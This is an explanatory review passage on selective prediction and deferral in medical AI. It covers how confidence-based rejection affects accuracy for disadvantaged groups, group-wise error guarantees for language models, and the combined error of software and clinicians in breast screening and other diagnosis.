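Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers rejected more cases. On CelebA, the worst group was blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The more confident the classifier was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, rejection raised accuracy in every group but widened the gap between them. Cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

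Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong. They scale the score so that zero means complete uncertainty. At threshold $\theta$, the accepted right answers have margins of at least $\theta$ and the accepted wrong ones have margins of at most $-\theta$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the group's accuracy is

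$$\frac{1-F(\theta)}{1-F(\theta)+F(-\theta)} .$$

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the distribution and leaves the two tails. If most of a group's margins are positive, the tail of right answers is usually larger, so rejection raises the group's accuracy. The reverse usually holds if most are negative. Jones and colleagues proved this for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on the lower tail, such as the normal distribution. For these, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if at least half of the group's answers are right at full coverage, and falls steadily otherwise.

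For example, suppose that 9,000 patients have normally distributed margins with a mean of 1.5, that another 1,000 have a mean of −0.25, and that the standard deviation is 1 in both groups.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, larger group | Error rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 1 | 66% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 68% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 77% |

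At the highest threshold, the smaller group makes up only 52 of the 2,831 accepted cases but accounts for 40 of the 42 remaining errors.

Jones and colleagues judge whether rejection treats groups evenly by comparing each classifier with an imaginary one that accepts the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers, but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example, this would give the smaller group an error rate of 33% at a threshold of 1, instead of 68%. Nobody could build such a classifier, because it requires knowing which answers are right. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups.

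The results on the five data sets show what can go wrong but not how often, because Jones and colleagues chose the data sets for the misleading clues that earlier work had found in them. They also selected the CheXpert-device training images so that the device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases. Their theory doesn't account for all of their results. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, yet it rose and then fell as coverage decreased.

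A different training method, group DRO, largely solved the problem. It trains a classifier to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. For these classifiers, the worst group's accuracy improved as coverage fell, though small gaps to the random reference remained on two data sets. The method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new cases.

### Dangerous cases among the accepted answers

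A low average error rate can also hide a high rate of one type of error. Suppose a system accepts 800 retina photographs, 20 of which show a dangerous disease. It calls 12 of those 20 healthy and gets everything else right. Its selective risk is only 1.5%, but it has missed 60% of the dangerous cases it accepted.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured this miss rate for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They sorted photographs into four grades of severity and counted the upper two as dangerous because those grades require treatment. They ran their network 30 times on each of 7,948 test photographs, drawing its weights at random for each run. The table shows how often the network assigned an accepted dangerous case to one of the two lower grades.

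| Score used for rejection | Missed at 80% coverage | Average over all coverages |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Overall disagreement between runs | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Variance of the dangerous grades | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| Toure and Stephens' score | 30.2% | 28.5% |

For the softmax score, the miss rate averaged over all coverages is so far above the rate at 80% coverage that it must be higher at some coverage below 80%. This is probably because the network's most confident answers are mostly "healthy", so the dangerous cases among them are mainly ones it has mistaken for healthy eyes.

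Toure and Stephens' score measures disagreement about each grade separately. If grade $k$ has an average probability of $\mu_k$ over the runs and a variance of $\sigma_k^2$, its uncertainty is

$$C_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k},$$

and the system rejects the photographs with the highest $C_k$ for a dangerous grade. Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters because a probability that stays near zero can't vary much. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a grade with an average probability of 0.06 gets an uncertainty of 0.021, while one with an average of 0.5 gets only 0.0025.

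The advantage depended on the network. With Monte Carlo dropout, the average miss rate was 41.9% for this score and 42.5% for overall disagreement. Another score in the paper, which checks whether the runs shift probability between safe and dangerous grades, reduced the average miss rate to 19.7%.

The miss rate also covers only accepted cases. A score can lower the miss rate by rejecting more of the dangerous cases, but those patients benefit only if whoever receives their cases recognises the disease.

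### A separate threshold for each group

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, extend error guarantees to groups arranged in a tree, with the whole population at the top and smaller groups below it:

1. Divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among all groups in the tree.
2. Starting with the smallest groups, find the lowest confidence threshold at which the upper bound on the group's error rate stays within the limit.
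3. Set each larger group's threshold using only the cases that the smaller groups' thresholds have left unanswered.
4. Accept a new case if it passes the threshold of any certified group it belongs to, trying the smallest group first.

They tested this on ARC-Challenge with a 10% error limit and $\delta=0.05$, grouping the questions into easy, medium and hard. The last column gives the share of 500 random splits in which the error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit.

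| Model | Coverage, one threshold → by group | Error rate | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

The group guarantees reduce coverage by between 21 and 37 percentage points. The resulting error rates are far below the 10% limit, so the method is more conservative than necessary. For Qwen3-4B, dividing $\delta$ among the five nodes of the tree accounted for about 11 of the 37 points. Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to setting the larger groups' thresholds on the harder questions left over from the smaller groups.

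Group thresholds are most useful when the mix of cases changes. In another test, hard questions made up a third of the calibration data and half of the test data. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded the limit for either model, but it did in 11% of trials for Gemma-3-4B.

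The groups here are questions sorted by difficulty, not groups of people. Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so a shift towards hard questions was also a shift towards low scores. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Protecting small groups of patients would take a lot of data. With ten groups, a 1% error limit and $\delta=0.05$, each group needs at least 528 accepted cases, with no errors among them. If a group makes up 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 52,800 patients to include that many. A hospital could instead look for cases from that group, provided it records who belongs to it.

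### The error rate of the whole pathway

Let $\phi$ be the coverage, $R$ the selective risk and $h_{\text{rej}}$ a clinician's error rate on the rejected cases. Out of $n$ cases, the system gets $\phi R n$ wrong and the clinician gets $(1-\phi)h_{\text{rej}}n$ wrong, so the error rate of the whole pathway is

$$E=\phi R+(1-\phi)\,h_{\text{rej}} .$$

The clinician's usual error rate, $h$, may be a poor estimate of $h_{\text{rej}}$ because it is an average over all cases, $h=\phi h_{\text{acc}}+(1-\phi)h_{\text{rej}}$, where $h_{\text{acc}}$ is the clinician's error rate on the cases that the system would accept. If the system rejects cases that are also hard for people, $h_{\text{rej}}$ is higher than $h$.

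Suppose a system has 80% coverage and a selective risk of 2%, and the rejected cases go to a radiologist whose error rate over all cases is 5%. If the radiologist's error rate on the rejected cases is also 5%, the pathway error is 2.6%, about half that of the radiologist working alone. If it is 15%, the pathway error is 4.6%.

Subtracting the two equations shows where the benefit comes from:

$$h-E=\phi\,(h_{\text{acc}}-R).$$

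If clinicians judge rejected cases just as they would without the system, the pathway beats them only if the system makes fewer errors than they do on the cases it accepts. The radiologist in the example has an error rate of 2.5% on those cases, so the gain is only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 points. If the radiologist's error rate on those cases were 1.5%, the pathway would be worse than the radiologist alone.

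Data from German breast screening show how much human error rates can differ between cases that software classifies as easy and other cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how software classified 201,079 exams that radiologists read without its support. A false alarm here is a recall for further tests that found no cancer.

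| Software's classification | Exams | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 107,164 | 1,137 | 1.1% |
| Not normal | 93,915 | 5,388 | 5.7% |
| All | 201,079 | 6,525 | 3.2% |

The second row includes 3,140 exams that the software considered highly suspicious rather than uncertain. Even if all of them had led to false alarms, the false-alarm rate for the remaining exams would be 2.5%, still more than twice the rate for normal exams. The figures don't show whether radiologists also miss more cancers among uncertain exams, because the study had not yet followed the women long enough to find missed cancers.

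### Referral in breast screening

Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, and a consensus conference follows if either finds something suspicious. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that took over some of one radiologist's decisions. The software cleared exams with very low suspicion scores, flagged those with very high scores and left the rest to the radiologist. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study.

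The researchers tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the cases to match their real proportions in screening.

| | Cancers found | Normal exams correctly cleared | Exams the software correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
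| Referral, most automated setting | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most sensitive setting | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall, but at the main setting the combination was better than either alone. The simulation used radiologists' actual decisions on the referred exams, so it accounts for how difficult those exams were. Referral didn't significantly reduce the share of cancers found in any clinical subgroup, whereas the software alone did worse than radiologists in several. The only cancers in the test set were ones that screening had detected, so the results don't cover cancers that both readers missed.

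Eisemann and colleagues later studied a version of the system in everyday use among 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the software and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous.

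Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, instead of having it assigned at random. Some preferred it for exams it had already tagged as normal, so the result relies on the adjustment for that habit. The study also doesn't test rejection directly, because radiologists still read the exams tagged as normal. Part of the gain came from warnings that appeared after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious exam to be harmless. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If the software had cleared all normal-tagged exams by itself, the programme would have missed 45 of the 2,881 cancers it found, or 1.6%.

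### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

A confidence threshold rejects cases the software is likely to get wrong, even if a clinician would do no better. If the software is wrong on 30% of the cases with a certain score and clinicians are wrong on 40% of them, rejecting those cases and sending them to clinicians adds errors.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that estimates, for each score the diagnostic software gives, whether the software or the clinician does better. The estimates are based on past cases with a known software score, clinician's decision and true diagnosis, and they depend on a chosen balance between finding disease and avoiding false alarms. Because cancers are rare, CoDoC smooths the estimates over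 neighbouring scores.

Researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. These cases include cancers that screening had missed.

| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
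| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

One setting found about 14 more cancers than the two readers but gave about 250 more women a false alarm. The paper still calls this false-alarm performance non-inferior because it allowed a margin of five percentage points. The other setting did better on both measures.

CoDoC can't help if the software's score doesn't indicate where clinicians do better. It reduced false alarms for three of five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues report that no deferral rule based on the score could have improved results significantly.

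Other studies find that the deferral rule and the division of labour affect how many cases clinicians must review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral methods for pleural effusion at the same F1 score of 0.96. The method that also took uncertainty into account deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the other. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Combining them reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

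### Judging a case that the software has declined

The Leibig and CoDoC simulations used decisions that clinicians had made without the system. In real use, clinicians may know that the software has declined a case, which could change their error rate. They might look more carefully, or expect disease and raise more false alarms. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings in which it explored CoDoC as hypothetical.

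Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds reading exams without a tag. But untagged exams are also harder, so we can't tell from the reading times how much of the difference comes from the tag. A direct test would randomly assign readers to see the same rejected exams with or without a notice that the software had declined them, and compare their errors.

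Showing the software's tentative answer carries a separate risk. Bernhardt and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong predictions misled even expert readers. Leibig and colleagues therefore designed their system to refer exams without showing its predictions.

### What clinicians would need to know about a brain-tumour system

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, evaluated software that uses MRI scans to outline a brain tumour and predict its grade and two genetic markers. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236.

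Uncertainty scores helped to detect errors in all tasks, but no method of computing them was always best. Combining a feature's uncertainty with uncertainty about the outline didn't consistently detect errors better than the feature's uncertainty alone. Clinicians would therefore need a separate confidence score for each feature. They would also need to know the coverage per patient, since they use all three features to classify a tumour. If the software accepts 90% of its predictions for each feature, the share of patients with all three accepted could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

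Calibration depended on the dropout rate, and moderate rates gave the most reliable probabilities. A clinician using a stated probability to help decide on treatment would need a calibration check for the exact version in use.

These measures all describe the software. To judge the whole pathway, clinicians would also need to know how often the software accepts a high-grade tumour as low-grade, and how often they themselves are wrong on the scans it rejects. A test set of this size can give only a rough estimate of the clinicians' error rate. At 80% coverage, the software would reject about 47 of the 236 cases. If clinicians got five of those wrong, the 95% interval for their error rate would run from 3.5% to 23%.
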